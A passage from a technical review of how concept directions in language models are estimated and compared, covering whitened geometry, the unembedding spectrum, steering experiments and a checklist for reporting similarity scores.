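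Ordinary steering also did fairly well when the added vector was a mean difference between hidden states. It often kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs stable, although the ranking of other words could shift. This agrees with the results from middle layers, where directions near the mean difference steered best.

### Identity and whitening compared by maximum likelihood

Nguyen and Leng compared the ordinary and whitened geometries for directions computed from hidden states. They start from differences dᵢ between the hidden states of contrasting prompts, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. They map each difference into another space with a matrix Ψ, scale it to length 1, and assume that the results scatter around the concept's true direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate, mapped back to the hidden states, is

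d̂ ∝ Σᵢ dᵢ / ‖Ψdᵢ‖

With Ψ = I, this averages the differences after scaling each to length 1. With Ψ = Cov(γ)^(1/2), it gives less weight to differences that would change the logits a lot. The plain mean difference uses no scaling.

In LLaMA-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all three methods gave very similar directions for truthfulness, using six question-and-answer examples, and for the utility of described situations, using 20 to 1,000 pairs. The directions were especially similar from the middle layers on. Nguyen and Leng attribute the agreement to a well-conditioned Cov(γ), but their plot of its singular values leaves out the top and bottom 1%, including the largest and smallest values, which determine the conditioning.

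The formula offers a simpler explanation. Because the estimate goes into the whitened space and back out, Ψ changes only the weight of each pair. Those weights hardly matter if the differences already point in similar directions. The result therefore doesn't show that whitening leaves cosines or projections unchanged.

The accuracy figures don't compare the two geometries either. They compare the new method with principal component analysis (PCA):

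| Test | Model | PCA | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 58.2% | 59.7% |
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2 13B Chat | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Average of three base models | 59.2% | 64.2% |

In a last-layer steering test with 15 contexts, the new method raised the odds of both "queen" and "King" relative to "king", as intended, while PCA lowered them. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so reversing the PCA vector might have fixed part of the problem.

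### Concepts in the unembedding spectrum

Hidden-state directions lean towards low-variance eigenvectors of the unembedding matrix, while token contrasts lean towards high-variance ones. Acharya and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers rotate meaning into low-variance parts of the space as they process text. But the formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W gives reason to expect this difference without any such rotation. Suppose that Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1) and a token contrast γ_W is (10, 1), so that 99% of its squared length lies along the high-variance axis. The matching hidden-state direction λ_W is (0.1, 1), with 99% along the low-variance axis. More generally, if the squared components of a contrast are proportional to the eigenvalues, those of the hidden-state direction are proportional to their inverses.

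Acharya and colleagues compared contrasts between concept words with a chance baseline of contrasts between 1,000 random pairs of tokens. They used the same score as before, which is negative when a contrast leans towards low-variance directions.

| Model | Random token pairs | Concept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.095 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.124 | 0.103 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.117 | 0.073 |
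| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.071 | 0.056 |

The concept words therefore differ more along high-variance directions than random words do. The slightly negative scores for random pairs may come from using an uncentered matrix, whose top eigenvector partly reflects the mean. The mean cancels when one token's vector is subtracted from another's.

Subtracting the hidden states of two related words could create the pattern by canceling whatever the words share along high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with trained probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, which scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models. A random direction also scores below zero, because it spreads its length evenly over all eigenvectors. In Qwen2.5-3B, random directions scored −0.175 and probes −0.185, so the probes add little support. The probes should also be grouped with the token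 contrasts, since an ideal last-layer probe for a concept is γ_W itself.

In a steering experiment, Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into its parts along the top 10%, middle 80% and bottom 10% of the eigenvectors. They added one part at a time in four layers and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Strength | Perplexity increase, top 10% | Perplexity increase, bottom 10% |
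|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 18,000% | 59,000% |

The high-variance part did more damage in three of the five models. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results, and several of these strengths nearly destroyed the model's predictions. Some extra damage would be expected because, in the last layer, a step along a high-variance eigenvector changes the logits more than a step of equal length along a low-variance one. The comparison should hold the change in the concept fixed, since a useful steering method must cause less damage for the same change.

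They explain the asymmetry by saying that high-variance directions carry grammar. Part-of-speech classifiers were more accurate with the top 10% of eigenvectors than with the bottom 10% in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Accuracy was 78 to 86% with all the eigenvectors, compared with 51 to 64% with only the top or bottom 10%. Grammatical information is therefore spread across the spectrum, and is at most slightly concentrated at the high-variance end.

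### Reporting a similarity score

A similarity score is hard to interpret unless readers know what kind of vectors it compares. In the table, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states h. Each inner product stays the same when every h is replaced by Ah.

| Vectors compared | Inner product | What the cosine measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two mean differences or steering vectors, u and v | uᵀΣ⁻¹v | Similarity relative to how hidden states vary |
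| Two probes, w₁ and w₂ | w₁ᵀΣw₂ | Correlation between their scores |
| Two unembedding differences, u and v | uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v | Similarity relative to how the vocabulary varies |

For a probe w and a steering vector v, the corresponding measure is

wᵀv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

It equals 1 for a discriminant probe and the mean difference from which it was computed. A report of any such score should then cover five points:

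- Name the model, the layer and the space, and say whether the vectors are hidden-state differences, probe weights or unembedding differences.
- Name the matrix and the texts or tokens behind it, including their number and weights. If the matrix needs a constant added to its eigenvalues, give the constant as a fraction of the average eigenvalue and test other values.
- Say whether the covariance is centered, and whether the vectors themselves are.
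- Run the whole calculation on a null model, such as shuffled labels or made-up word groups, with new directions and the same sample sizes.
- Give the raw and corrected scores side by side, with the null results for both.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* gives most of the details of its matrix, including the two datasets and the token position used for its 600 hidden states. A reader would also need the raw cosine and the range that shuffled labels produce to judge whether −0.23 in layer 30 is a strong opposition.

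Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, build the null model into the score itself. They compare the geometry of concepts in different models, then repeat the comparison 200 times with shuffled data to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

with negative values set to 0. If a similarity of 0.60 has a threshold of 0.50 and a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.65, the same similarity would count as 0.
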